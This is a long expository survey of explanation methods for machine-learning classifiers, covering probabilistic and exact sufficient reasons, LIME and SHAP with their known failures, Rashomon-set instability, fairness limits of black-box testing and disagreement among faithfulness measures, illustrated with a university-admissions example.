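The admissions classifier shows how sampling can go wrong. Suppose a sampler fixes W and leaves each of the applicant's other features unchanged nine times in ten. Most of the altered applicants still have good grades, and those who don't usually have both F and E. The classifier admits 98% of the altered applicants, so W alone would meet a target of 95%. But when applicants with work experience are drawn from the classifier's own distribution, it admits only 81%. Altering images of digits causes a similar problem, since many of the altered images don't look like digits anyone would write.

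This comparison favours the new method, because the method chose its pixels using the same circuit that measured the results. Anchors may well have reached 95% precision on its own altered images. The result shows that precision measured on altered copies can differ greatly from precision on realistic inputs, although "realistic" here means realistic according to what the circuit has learned.

On census data with 11 features, Anchors did about as well as the new method. Its reasons held with 98% probability using two features on average, while the new method's held with 88% probability using one feature, 95% using two and 98% using three. Exact reasons, which always hold, needed 4.3 features on average, roughly twice as many as the new method needed for 95%.

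### How hard it is to find the shortest reason

Another approach sets the probability first and looks for the shortest reason that reaches it. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) call such reasons probabilistic abductive explanations in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*. They assume that the features are independent and every value is equally likely, so they can calculate the probability by counting inputs. In one example, a decision tree uses three features, and an exact reason needs two of them. Fixing one feature alone leaves 16 possible inputs, 15 of which get the same class, so that feature is a reason with probability 93.75%.

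Finding the shortest such reason is hard for most kinds of classifier. The hardness results below come from several papers that Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) review, and the last two rows are from Izza and colleagues.

| Classifier | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Decide whether k features can reach a given probability | NP^PP-hard |
| Decision tree | The same | NP-hard |
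| Random forest | The same, but with certainty | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Linear function | A relaxed version of the task | Approximate answers in polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Find a reason from which no single feature can go | Polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes | The same | Fast if the numbers involved are small |

NP^PP-hard problems combine a search with a count. The computer has to search through the sets of k features and, for each one it checks, count how many of exponentially many inputs keep the same class. Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems also require more than a search, because checking a set means showing that no input contradicts it.

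For neural networks and decision trees with d features, even finding a reason whose length is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest is NP-hard, for any α above zero. Listing every feature already gives a reason at most d times as long as the shortest, so in the worst case a fast method could guarantee little improvement over that.

Adding a feature can also make a probabilistic reason much weaker, whereas it never makes an exact reason wrong. For example, the classifier admits an applicant who has W, F and E but poor grades at 56.4%. W alone has a same-decision probability of 81%. Adding the poor grades lowers it to 6%, and then adding F and E raises it to 100%.

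A program that removes one feature at a time can therefore stop too early, because it stops once removing any single feature would break the guarantee, even if removing several would not. The last two rows of the table refer to the sets it stops at, which Izza and colleagues call locally minimal. These seem to be good enough in practice, since in tests on decision trees, 99.8% of them could not be shortened by removing any combination of features. One order of removal may still lead to a reason with two features where another leads to a reason with one.

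### What the last few per cent cost

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, applied this approach to larger classifiers by estimating the probabilities instead of calculating them exactly. For random forests they used sampling. To estimate a probability to within ε, except for a chance of error δ, it is enough to draw

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random inputs. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 740, however many features there are. For binarized neural networks, whose internal signals can only be +1 or −1, they wrote the network as a logical formula and used software that approximately counts its solutions.

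The program starts from an exact reason and removes features as long as the estimate stays above the target. These are some of the average lengths:

| Classifier and data | Target | Exact reason | Probabilistic reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, radar signals | 95% | 21.5 | 2.9 |
| Random forest, credit | 95% | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| Random forest, soybean diseases | 95% | 15.6 | 8.9 |
| Random forest, artificial parity data | 95% | 6.8 | 6.4 |
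| Binarized network, images of 0 and 8 | 99% | 28.8 | 10.1 |
| Binarized network, images of 2 and 6 | 99% | 18.6 | 12.0 |

The saving varies from almost nothing to nearly 90%. In the parity data, the class depends on whether the number of certain features present is odd or even. Leaving out any of these features makes both classes equally likely, so accepting exceptions saves nothing.

Explaining one decision took at most a few seconds for the forests, but between half a minute and six minutes on average for the networks. Eleven of 100 attempts on images of the digits 0 and 8 ran out of time.

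The 99% for the networks means something different from the 99% that Wang and colleagues report. For the networks, every black-and-white image is equally likely, so once the program has fixed ten pixels, nearly all the matching images look like random noise. A reason that holds for 99% of those images might hold for a larger or smaller share of handwritten ones.

### Weights instead of a list

A list of features shows which ones mattered to a decision, but not how much or in which direction. It also suits yes-or-no decisions better than numerical predictions such as an interest rate. In September 2026, Koriche and colleagues proposed using short linear formulas as explanations. In their example, a bank's model sets a customer's rate at 8%. The explanation is that a short credit history adds 11 percentage points and a low debt ratio subtracts 3.

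Each feature counts as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and the formula w multiplies it by a weight. The formula may use at most k features and has to give exactly the model's output for the customer in question, a condition called anchoring. Koriche and colleagues then distinguish two errors:

- The relevance error looks only at inputs for which the formula gives the same result as for the customer. It measures how far the model's outputs for these inputs differ from the customer's. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is the probability of a different decision.
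- The fidelity error looks at all inputs in the neighbourhood and measures how far the formula is from the model.

A user who wants to know why the model gave this output needs a low relevance error, but minimising it is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. The fidelity error is much easier to estimate by sampling, and Koriche and colleagues prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

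where σ sets how close the sampled inputs stay to the original. The proof is short. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), independently of the others, so all k features in the formula keep theirs with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. The formula then gives the same result as for the customer, which by anchoring is the model's own output for the customer. So on every input that counts towards the relevance error, the two errors are identical, and these inputs make up at least that share of the neighbourhood. With five features, the factor is 4.8 for σ = 1 and 1.3 for σ = 3.

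A formula with a low fidelity error must be relevant, but a relevant formula can still have a high fidelity error if it is wrong about inputs unlike the customer's.

Koriche and colleagues tested two ways of minimising the fidelity error. One uses an exact solver, and the other repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then keeps only k of them and restores the anchoring. They explained 160 outputs of neural networks trained on 16 datasets, with five features per formula and σ = 1, which flips each feature with probability 27%. The two methods gave almost equally good formulas. The exact solver proved its answers optimal on every dataset with up to 69 yes-or-no features, but almost never on larger ones. The other method always took less than 0.15 seconds.

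LIME, the surrogate method, did not reproduce the model's output in any of the 160 cases. Its fidelity error was often lower than the exact solver's, because it did not have to meet the anchoring condition. But its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. On credit approvals, 4.3% of the inputs that matched LIME's formula got a different decision, compared with 0.7% for the exact solver. This is a good argument for anchoring, although LIME was not designed to minimise relevance error.

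The short formulas were not always adequate. On Nomao, a dataset with 149 yes-or-no features, the exact solver's relevance error was 22.5%, so more than one in five matching inputs got a different decision. The user also has to choose σ, and the neighbourhood treats the features as independent, so it can include customers who could not exist.

### Features that explain a whole classifier

Each of these reasons explains a single decision. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for a few features that account for a classifier's decisions in general. They define the global relevance of a set of features as the probability that two random inputs get the same decision if they have the same values for those features. The explanation names the features but not their values.

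In the admissions example with equally likely values, W and G are the best pair. Applicants who have both always get in, and those who have neither never do. Applicants with exactly one of the two get in only if they also have F and E, which happens a quarter of the time. Two random applicants who both have only W, or both have only G, therefore get the same decision with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%. Averaging over the four combinations of W and G gives a global relevance of (100 + 62.5 + 62.5 + 100)/4, or about 81%.

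Koriche and Bounia's method relies on another way to calculate the global relevance. If admission counts as +1 and rejection as −1, the average decisions in the four groups are 1, −0.5, −0.5 and −1, and the average of their squares is 0.625. Adding 1 to this average of squares and halving the result always gives the global relevance, here (1 + 0.625)/2, or about 81%. A technique from Fourier analysis splits the average of squares into contributions from single features and combinations of features. The program estimates the large contributions by querying the classifier, discards features with little influence, and tries every small set of those that remain.

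This method provably finds a set whose error is within ε of the best possible, except with probability δ. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features but grows quickly with k. The theorem holds for any yes-or-no classifier, even one whose internal workings are hidden, but it requires independent features with a limited number of values. Explaining decisions on average over all inputs is therefore easier than explaining a single decision.

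The new method's main advantage is with features that matter only together. In one artificial test, one feature was somewhat informative alone, and the others were useful only as a complete group. A greedy method, which adds the best single feature at each step, picked the somewhat informative feature and then usually stopped, leaving an error of 25%. The new method found the right set in all 40 runs.

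On nine real datasets, the difference was small. The new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211, but the greedy method's error was never more than 0.018 from the best. The greedy method also finished in a fraction of a second, whereas the new method took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features on the datasets whose times are given in the paper's main text.

The theorem guaranteed little in these tests. Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35, although the error can never exceed 0.5, and they used a hundredth of the samples the proof requires. The good results are therefore experimental and do not follow from the proof.

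The independence assumption also lets the calculation include impossible combinations of features. For COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the best three features were whether the person was over 31, whether they had more than two prior offences, and whether they were under 25. The calculation included people who were both over 31 and under 25. Koriche and Bounia list extending the method to dependent features as future work.

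### When the person who asks is the exception

One objection to all probabilistic reasons is that people who ask about a decision want to know about their own case, and a reason that holds for 95% of similar people may leave out what mattered in theirs.

The applicant with W, F and E but poor grades shows that this can happen. According to the outputs that Shih and colleagues list, the classifier would give this applicant 25.5% without the exam pass, and so reject them. The shortest reason with a same-decision probability of at least 90% is "W and F", with 93%.

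That figure is correct for applicants in general, but 98% of admitted applicants with W and F have good grades. The classifier admits only 23% of applicants with W, F and poor grades. This applicant got in because of the exam, which the explanation omits. The classifier would reject a friend with the same background and poor grades who relied on the explanation and skipped the exam.

Defenders of probabilistic reasons can reply that the 93% is only meant to describe other people who share the two features, since the applicant's own decision is already known. This reply is fair if the reader is an auditor who wants to know how the classifier usually behaves, but it does not help the applicant, who asked about their own decision.

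A stricter target of 95% would help in this case. No pair of features reaches it, so the program would have to return the exact reason, "W, F and E". But any target below 100% allows exceptions, and the person who asks may be one of them.

For yes-or-no features, the program can check for this by changing each omitted feature in turn and running the classifier again. Here, changing the exam result reverses the decision, so the program should add it to the reason. The check takes one run per omitted feature, but it misses features that would reverse the decision only if several changed at once.

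When an exact reason is practical to compute, it is safer to compute it first and then shorten it, as Izza and colleagues do. The program can then show how much each omission lowers the guarantee. For this applicant, leaving the exam out of "W, F and E" lowers it from 100% to 93%, and leaving out the work experience lowers it to 84%. The applicant can read the short version and still look up what it omits.

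## Surrogates and Shapley scores: the limits of post-hoc explanation

The most widely used explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, assign each feature a number instead of listing features that determine a decision. By May 2025, the paper that introduced SHAP had more than 34,000 citations, according to a passage quoted in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). Both tools work with almost any model, but their numbers are easy to misread.

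### How LIME fits its surrogate

LIME fits its surrogate, usually a linear formula, to the model's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. Each copy gets a weight that falls with its distance from the original. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the quantity that LIME minimises as

weighted error of the formula + penalty for the formula's complexity

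with

weight of a copy z = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original input, d is the distance between the two, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

One applicant in the university admissions example has work experience (W) and good grades (G) and is applying for the first time (F), but failed the entrance exam (E). The classifier admits this applicant because W and G are enough. There are only 16 possible applicants, so the formula can be fitted to all of them without sampling, with admission counted as 1 and rejection as 0. If each changed feature divides a copy's weight by four and there is no complexity penalty, the best linear formula has coefficients of 0.70 each for W and G, 0.06 for F and −0.26 for the failed exam.

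The exam gets a negative weight because some of the altered copies lack work experience or good grades, and a pass could still get those copies admitted. The applicant has both, so a pass would have made no difference. The formula also gives 0.93 for the applicant instead of 1.

The numbers depend on the width σ, and nothing about the classifier determines which width is right. If all 16 applicants count equally, the failed exam gets −0.25 and F gets 0.25. If each change divides an applicant's weight by nine, the values are −0.16 and 0.02. As the neighbourhood narrows further, both shrink towards zero, while the values for W and G approach 1.

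### How SHAP divides the credit

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features as players. The value of a set of features, v(S), is the expected prediction when only those features are known, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). A feature's Shapley score is

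score of i = Σₛ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features and S runs over all sets that leave out i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change in the expected prediction when someone learns i, over all orders in which they could learn the features.

For the same applicant, suppose that all 16 combinations are equally likely and that the output is again the yes-or-no decision. The classifier admits six of the 16, so the expected prediction starts at 37.5%. If someone learns W, F, E and G in that order, it goes to 62.5%, 75%, 50% and 100%. In this order W gets 25 points, F gets 12.5, the failed exam gets −25 and G gets 50. If they learn W and G first, the prediction reaches 100% at once and the other two features get nothing. Averaging over all 24 orders gives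 the Shapley scores in this table:

| Method | W | G | F | Failed exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, each change divides the weight by four | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.06 | −0.26 |
| Shapley score | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.052 | −0.115 |

The Shapley scores add up to 0.625, the difference between the applicant's output of 1 and the average of 0.375. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) explains that only Shapley's formula has both this property and three others: features that always contribute equally get equal scores, a feature that never contributes gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores. Lundberg and Lee made a similar claim about SHAP without proving it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) shows that their claim is false as stated, but that a modified version is correct.

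"When only those features are known" can mean two things if features are related. Suppose that half of all applicants have good grades, half have work experience, and the two features agree for 90% of applicants. A simpler classifier admits exactly those with good grades. Consider an applicant with both:

- The conditional version fills in the unknown features with values that are typical given the known ones. It scores grades at 0.3 and work experience at 0.2, because work experience makes good grades likely.
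- The marginal version fills them in from the whole population, ignoring the known ones. It scores grades at 0.5 and work experience at 0, because the classifier never uses work experience.

The most common SHAP software uses the marginal version, which is better for identifying which inputs a model uses but runs the model on combinations of inputs that rarely occur. Because LIME and SHAP rely on such combinations, a model's owner can manipulate the explanations to hide how the model treats real people. In the 16-applicant example, the features are independent, so both versions give the same scores.

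### Why the scores and the reasons differ

For the applicant who failed the exam, "W and G" is the only sufficient reason. Neither F nor the exam result appears in it, yet both have nonzero Shapley scores.

A sufficient reason allows no exceptions, whereas a Shapley score averages a feature's effect over stages of partial knowledge. If we know only that an applicant has work experience and is applying for the first time, learning that they failed the exam lowers their chance of admission from 75% to 50%. This effect is real, but it disappears once we also know that their grades are good. An applicant who read the exam's score of −0.115 as "my exam result counted against me" would be wrong about their own case.

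Researchers who study exact reasons call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In the admissions example, the two relevant features at least have the highest scores, but this is not guaranteed in general.

### When the deciding feature scores zero

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a small model in which the only relevant feature has a Shapley score of zero. It has two yes-or-no features, here called A and B, and a numerical output:

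| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Whenever A is 1, the output is 1, whatever B is, so A seems to explain why the output is 1 when A and B are both 1. Yet A's Shapley score is zero. The average output is 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 when only A is known and 1.25 when only B is known. Learning A first therefore raises the average by 0.25, and learning it after B lowers the average by 0.25, so the two changes cancel. B scores 0.25, even though it has no effect when A is 1.

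The bottom half of the table causes this, because its rows enter the averages even though they have no bearing on what happens when A is 1. Marques-Silva and colleagues write the outputs in those rows as 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α, and the table uses α = 0.25. For any α, A scores zero and B scores α, so changing α can give B any score without changing the outputs where A is 1.

In a larger example with four features, two features together determine the class and both score zero, while the two irrelevant ones score −0.042 and −0.208. Létoffé and colleagues show that the deciding feature can also score zero in a model whose inputs and output are real numbers and whose output changes continuously. This answers the objection that the earlier classifiers are artificial because the calculation averages class numbers as if they were quantities. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves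 that an irrelevant feature can also outscore a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with arbitrarily many variables.

These examples assume that all inputs are equally likely, and the exact zero depends on that assumption. If B were 1 for 60% of inputs instead of half, A would score −0.05 and B would score 0.20. The ranking would still be the wrong way round for someone who wants to know what fixed the output. The examples prove that scores can be misleading, but they don't show how often this happens with models that people use.

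### The defence: a question about averages

A defender of Shapley scores can reply that the critics are judging them by the wrong standard, because a score measures how much a feature changes the expected output on average and was never meant to measure relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and rejects it, arguing that if a feature of the greatest importance to a prediction can get a score of zero, it is unclear what the score could mean without misleading people.

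The defence is right about what the formula calculates. A's score of zero and the exam's score of −0.115 are both correct as averages. The exam's score would be of some use to an admissions officer who wanted to know how failing the exam usually changes an applicant's prospects, given partial information.

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who proposed this use of Shapley values before SHAP existed, took a score of zero to mean that a feature makes no contribution. Anyone who defends the scores as averages has to give up that reading, because A shows that a zero can also come from two contributions that cancel. Displaying the separate changes of +0.25 and −0.25 would at least reveal this, but the usual bar chart of scores does not.

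### Scores that follow the sufficient reasons

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute these problems to the value function and keep Shapley's formula. They replace the average output with a function v(S) that is 1 if the features in S are enough to fix the decision and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only in the orders where adding it to the features already known fixes the decision. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure the power of voters, who get credit when their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

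For the applicant who failed the exam, W and G now score 0.5 each, and F and E score 0. For an applicant with all four features, whose decision has three sufficient reasons, W and G score 1/3 each, and F and E score 1/6 each. In the small model with A and B, A gets the whole score of 1.

A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and renumbering the classes does not change it. But the scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counts against a decision, and they do not reflect how confident the classifier is.

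They are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. A score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features would show which features are relevant, so such scores cannot be computed quickly for those classifiers unless every NP problem can be solved quickly.

Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore estimate the scores with a program called nuSHAP, which samples random orders of the features. For complex models, it also tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, as Cooper and Amgoud do for their sample-based reasons, so the results may be wrong for the model itself. Suppose the sample includes a rejected applicant who differs from the admitted one only in lacking work experience (W), but no rejected applicant who has it. W would then get the whole score of 1 and G would get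 zero, even though the classifier rejects people who have W without G.

In tests on eleven datasets, Létoffé and colleagues gave nuSHAP the same samples that SHAP had used and compared the two rankings of features. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement averaged 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers but about 0 on images of handwritten digits. This disagreement is evidence that the choice of value function matters a great deal in practice. Létoffé and colleagues also treat it as evidence against SHAP, but it counts against SHAP only for someone who already accepts relevance as the standard.

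### Equally good models with opposite rankings

Retraining a model with a different random seed may produce one that is just as accurate but uses the features differently. The set of models that fit the data about equally well is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Feature scores often conflict between models in this set, according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025).

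Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP scores over many cases. They consider three requirements:

- Faithful: if one feature is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
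- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem applies to groups of collinear (correlated) features. It assumes that for any two features in a group, some model gives more importance to the first and another gives more importance to the second. Under this assumption, no ranking can meet all three requirements.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose one model relies more on grades and another relies more on work experience. A complete ranking has to put one of these two features first, say grades. A stable ranking has to put grades first for both models, so it is not faithful to the model that relies more on work experience. Caraker and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This version needs no axioms beyond the assumption about opposite orders.

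For example, one classifier might admit exactly the applicants with good grades, and another exactly those with work experience. Since the two features agree for 90% of applicants, the classifiers make the same decision about those applicants, and they could easily be equally accurate. Marginal SHAP gives grades an overall importance of 0.5 and work experience 0 for the first classifier, and the reverse for the second. Conditional SHAP also ranks the features differently for the two classifiers. For an applicant with both features, it gives 0.3 to the feature the classifier uses and 0.2 to the other.

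The proof is so short that the result depends almost entirely on the assumption. Caraker and colleagues justify it by symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. Real features are rarely interchangeable in this way. One of two correlated features may carry more information, and then every good model might rank it first. There is also no conflict if training always produces the same model or has a built-in bias toward some features.

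Whether rankings change in practice is therefore a matter for experiment. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. The size of the problem depends on the kind of model:

- Lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others, can give all the importance to an arbitrary choice.
- Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, so a feature that gets used early keeps an advantage. For a correlation of 0.9, the simplest version of their theory predicts that this feature will be 5.3 times as important as its partner. The ratios they measured, based on how often trees split on each feature, were between 1.3 and 2.5, so the theory gives only a rough idea of the size.
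- Random forests train their trees independently, so the importance of interchangeable features evens out as the number of trees grows.

Their remedy, DASH, trains many models with different seeds and averages the absolute values of their SHAP scores. In the example with two classifiers, grades and work experience would both average 0.25. DASH reports a tie when the difference between two averages is small compared with its statistical error, so it gives up completeness to gain stability. It needs about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference in average importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If σ is three times Δ, DASH needs 25 models.

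The averaged ranking describes what models trained on these data tend to use, which is useful to a scientist who wants to learn about the data. It is less useful to a rejected applicant, because a single model made the decision and may have relied entirely on grades. The impossibility does not arise when explaining one fixed model. A ranking can be faithful to that model and complete, and it does not need to fit models the university never used.

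The theorem does not cover exact reasons, because they do not rank features, but retraining affects them too. For an applicant with both good grades and work experience, the only sufficient reason is "good grades" with one classifier and "work experience" with the other. Each reason is provably correct for its own classifier. An exact method removes approximation error, but it cannot remove the arbitrariness in which model the training happened to produce.

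### What inputs and outputs can and cannot settle

LIME and the general version of SHAP only need to run a model and record its outputs. Popoola and Sheppard argue that methods limited to this access can never certify that a model reaches its decisions fairly. They call explanations fair if people who are alike in everything relevant to the task get the same range of explanations, regardless of race, gender or other protected characteristics.

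The proof sketch compares a fair model with an unfair one that gives the same outputs on every input the explanation method tries. The method's explanations depend only on these outputs, so they are the same for both models. The models can still differ on other inputs, including those of real people.

This works if the method leaves some inputs untried, as it must in practice, since 50 yes-or-no features allow about a quadrillion possible inputs. Popoola and Sheppard also claim that even unlimited data would not help, but their argument for this is weaker. Their definition of fairness depends only on the explanations, so two models with identical explanations for every possible person would be either both fair or both unfair. Complete knowledge of the outputs also settles some questions about fairness. For example, the table of all 16 admissions decisions shows whether changing F alone could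 ever reverse a decision, which is the bias test that Darwiche and Hirth derived from sufficient reasons.

Even a full table of the model's outputs leaves other questions unanswered. A model that never sees an applicant's race may still respond to their postcode, which can stand in for race. To decide whether that is unfair, one has to know how race and postcode are connected in the world, which the table does not show.

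The table also does not show how the model reached its decisions. The naive Bayes classifier multiplies odds, while the diagram that Shih and colleagues compiled from it reaches a decision through a sequence of up to four questions. Both give the same decision for all 16 applicants, so no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish them.

Exact reasons avoid the problem of untried inputs because they come from the model itself and cover every input. They are also post-hoc, so Popoola and Sheppard's conclusion that post-hoc methods in general cannot certify fairness is too broad. But exact reasons share the other two limits. They do not show whether a postcode stands in for race, and they are identical for the naive Bayes classifier and the diagram, so they cannot show which of the two computations took place. Only a built-in explanation, such as the proof that a logic program used, can show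 which computation took place.

### Faithful by which measure?

If explanations can go wrong, the natural response is to measure how faithful they are and keep the best. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that accepted measures can disagree about which explanation that is. Three of the measures they study are:

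- Infidelity uses the feature scores to predict how much the model's output will change when the input changes, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency keeps only the most important features and records how far the output falls. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the most important features and records how far the output falls. Higher is better.

Their example is a model with four features that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three sets of feature scores. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they treat the two highest-scoring features as the important ones.

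| Feature scores | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best by one measure, shown in bold. The scores in the top row match the effect of removing each feature separately, so their infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 are nearly useless on their own, giving an output of 1. Features 3 and 4 look unimportant when removed one at a time, yet removing both lowers the output by 19.

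Every number in this example is exact, so there is no measurement error, and adding a feature never lowers the output. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of scores does not come with one. The scores could be read as predicting the effect of small changes, or as claiming that the top features are enough to produce the output or that the output depends on them. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that they differ in which altered inputs they use, what response from the model they reward, and how they combine the results.

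On this account, the right measure depends on what people will use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of Shapley scores that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. The official guidance requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually scored, so a merely plausible explanation is not enough. It does not prescribe a single method, and its examples include comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants and with the average of those who only just passed. An applicant whose income lies between the two averages could be given "low income" as a reason under one comparison but not the other.

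Exact reasons have an advantage because each is a definite claim that a computer can prove or refute. "W and G" is a sufficient reason for admitting the applicant who failed the exam, regardless of the choice of measure. But someone still has to decide which claim is worth making. The same applicant has two necessary reasons, "W" and "G", since losing either would have led to a rejection. The sufficient reason would reassure an applicant worried about the failed exam, and the necessary reasons would warn one thinking of leaving the work experience off the form.

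## The trade-off between fidelity, accuracy and readability

The claim that explanations reduce accuracy can mean two things. A model simple enough to read may predict less accurately than a complex one, or a simple surrogate used to explain a complex model may misdescribe it. Eshbaugh's insurance example shows both problems. If an insurer replaced the neural network with a linear formula fitted directly to the costs, its predictions would be less accurate. If it kept the network and used the linear surrogate to explain it, the predictions would be just as accurate, but the explanations would sometimes be wrong about the network.

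### What fidelity guarantees about accuracy

For a classifier, accuracy is the proportion of cases it gets right, and a surrogate's fidelity is the proportion of cases where it gives the same answer as the model. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong. Their accuracies can therefore differ only because of the cases where they disagree, which make up a proportion of 1 − fidelity:

|accuracy of surrogate − accuracy of model| ≤ 1 − fidelity

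Suppose there are two classes, the model is 95% accurate and the surrogate has a fidelity of 90%. Out of 1,000 cases, the model gets 950 right, and the surrogate disagrees with it on 100. The surrogate's accuracy depends on where those 100 disagreements fall:

| | Surrogate at its worst | Surrogate at its best |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, surrogate agrees | 850 | 900 |
| Model right, surrogate disagrees | 100 | 50 |
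| Model wrong, surrogate agrees | 50 | 0 |
| Model wrong, surrogate disagrees | 0 | 50 |
| Surrogate right | 850 | 950 |

The surrogate's accuracy is lowest, at 85%, if it disagrees with the model only where the model is right. It is highest, at 95%, if the surrogate corrects all 50 of the model's errors, because the other 50 disagreements must then fall on cases the model got right.

In the right-hand column, the surrogate is as accurate as the model but gives a different answer in one case out of ten. Equal accuracy is therefore no evidence that a surrogate describes the model. In both columns, 100 people would get an explanation of a decision that the model did not make.

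The bound applies to proportions of correct answers, not to R², the score used in the insurance example. The surrogate there scored 0.92 against the network, but its score against the actual costs was 0.20 below the network's, far more than the 0.08 the bound would allow if it applied to R². R² uses squared errors, which can grow quickly because errors in the same direction add up before they are squared. If the network is wrong by 3 and the surrogate differs from it by 1 in the same direction, the squared error rises from 9 to 16.

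### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should not use surrogates and similar explanations to justify complex models in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare. Rudin wrote that trying to explain such models is "likely to perpetuate bad practices", and that people should instead design models that are readable from the start.

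The figures above support part of this argument. A surrogate with less than 100% fidelity gives some people a wrong explanation, while one with 100% fidelity makes the same decisions as the model and so could replace it.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a black box, meaning a model that is secret or too complicated to understand. Machine learning developed around tasks such as online advertising, where single errors matter little. For high-stakes decisions, the paper recommends aiming for a readable model that is as accurate as the black box, and argues that a black box is probably never necessary. It also says that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so they cannot know how much accuracy, if any, they would have lost by using one.

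One reply is that readable models are sometimes less accurate, and that explanations of a black box are good enough. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a readable model, a generalised additive model that adds up one curve per feature. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the readable model ranked about 100 pairs in 1,000 wrongly and the black box about 83. The study also turned the black box's explanations into a predictor, which did almost as well as the black box. It concludes that someone who keeps the black box and explains it gives up little of what a readable model would have shown, though it does not consider the question settled.

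An error in the same study supports Rudin. Reading the LIME software's output in the obvious way reversed the sign of every coefficient, so features that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. The researchers noticed this during development and added a test for it. The black box still predicted well because the error affected only the explanation. In a readable model, reversed signs would have ruined the predictions, making the error hard to miss.

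Another reply is that the trade-off depends on the data. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), simple models can match complex ones where the relationships are simple or well understood, but the gap is likely to be larger for data with very many features or subtle patterns. Rudin's position is also hard to test in general because, as *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes, there is no agreed objective measure of readability, so researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses but not how much readability it gains.

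### Why noise can make simple models accurate

Theory gives a reason to expect models that are both accurate and readable. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that because outcomes are noisy, many different models fit the data about equally well. These models make up the Rashomon set. If the set fills a large enough region in the space of possible functions, it should also contain simple functions, because simple functions can approximate complicated ones.

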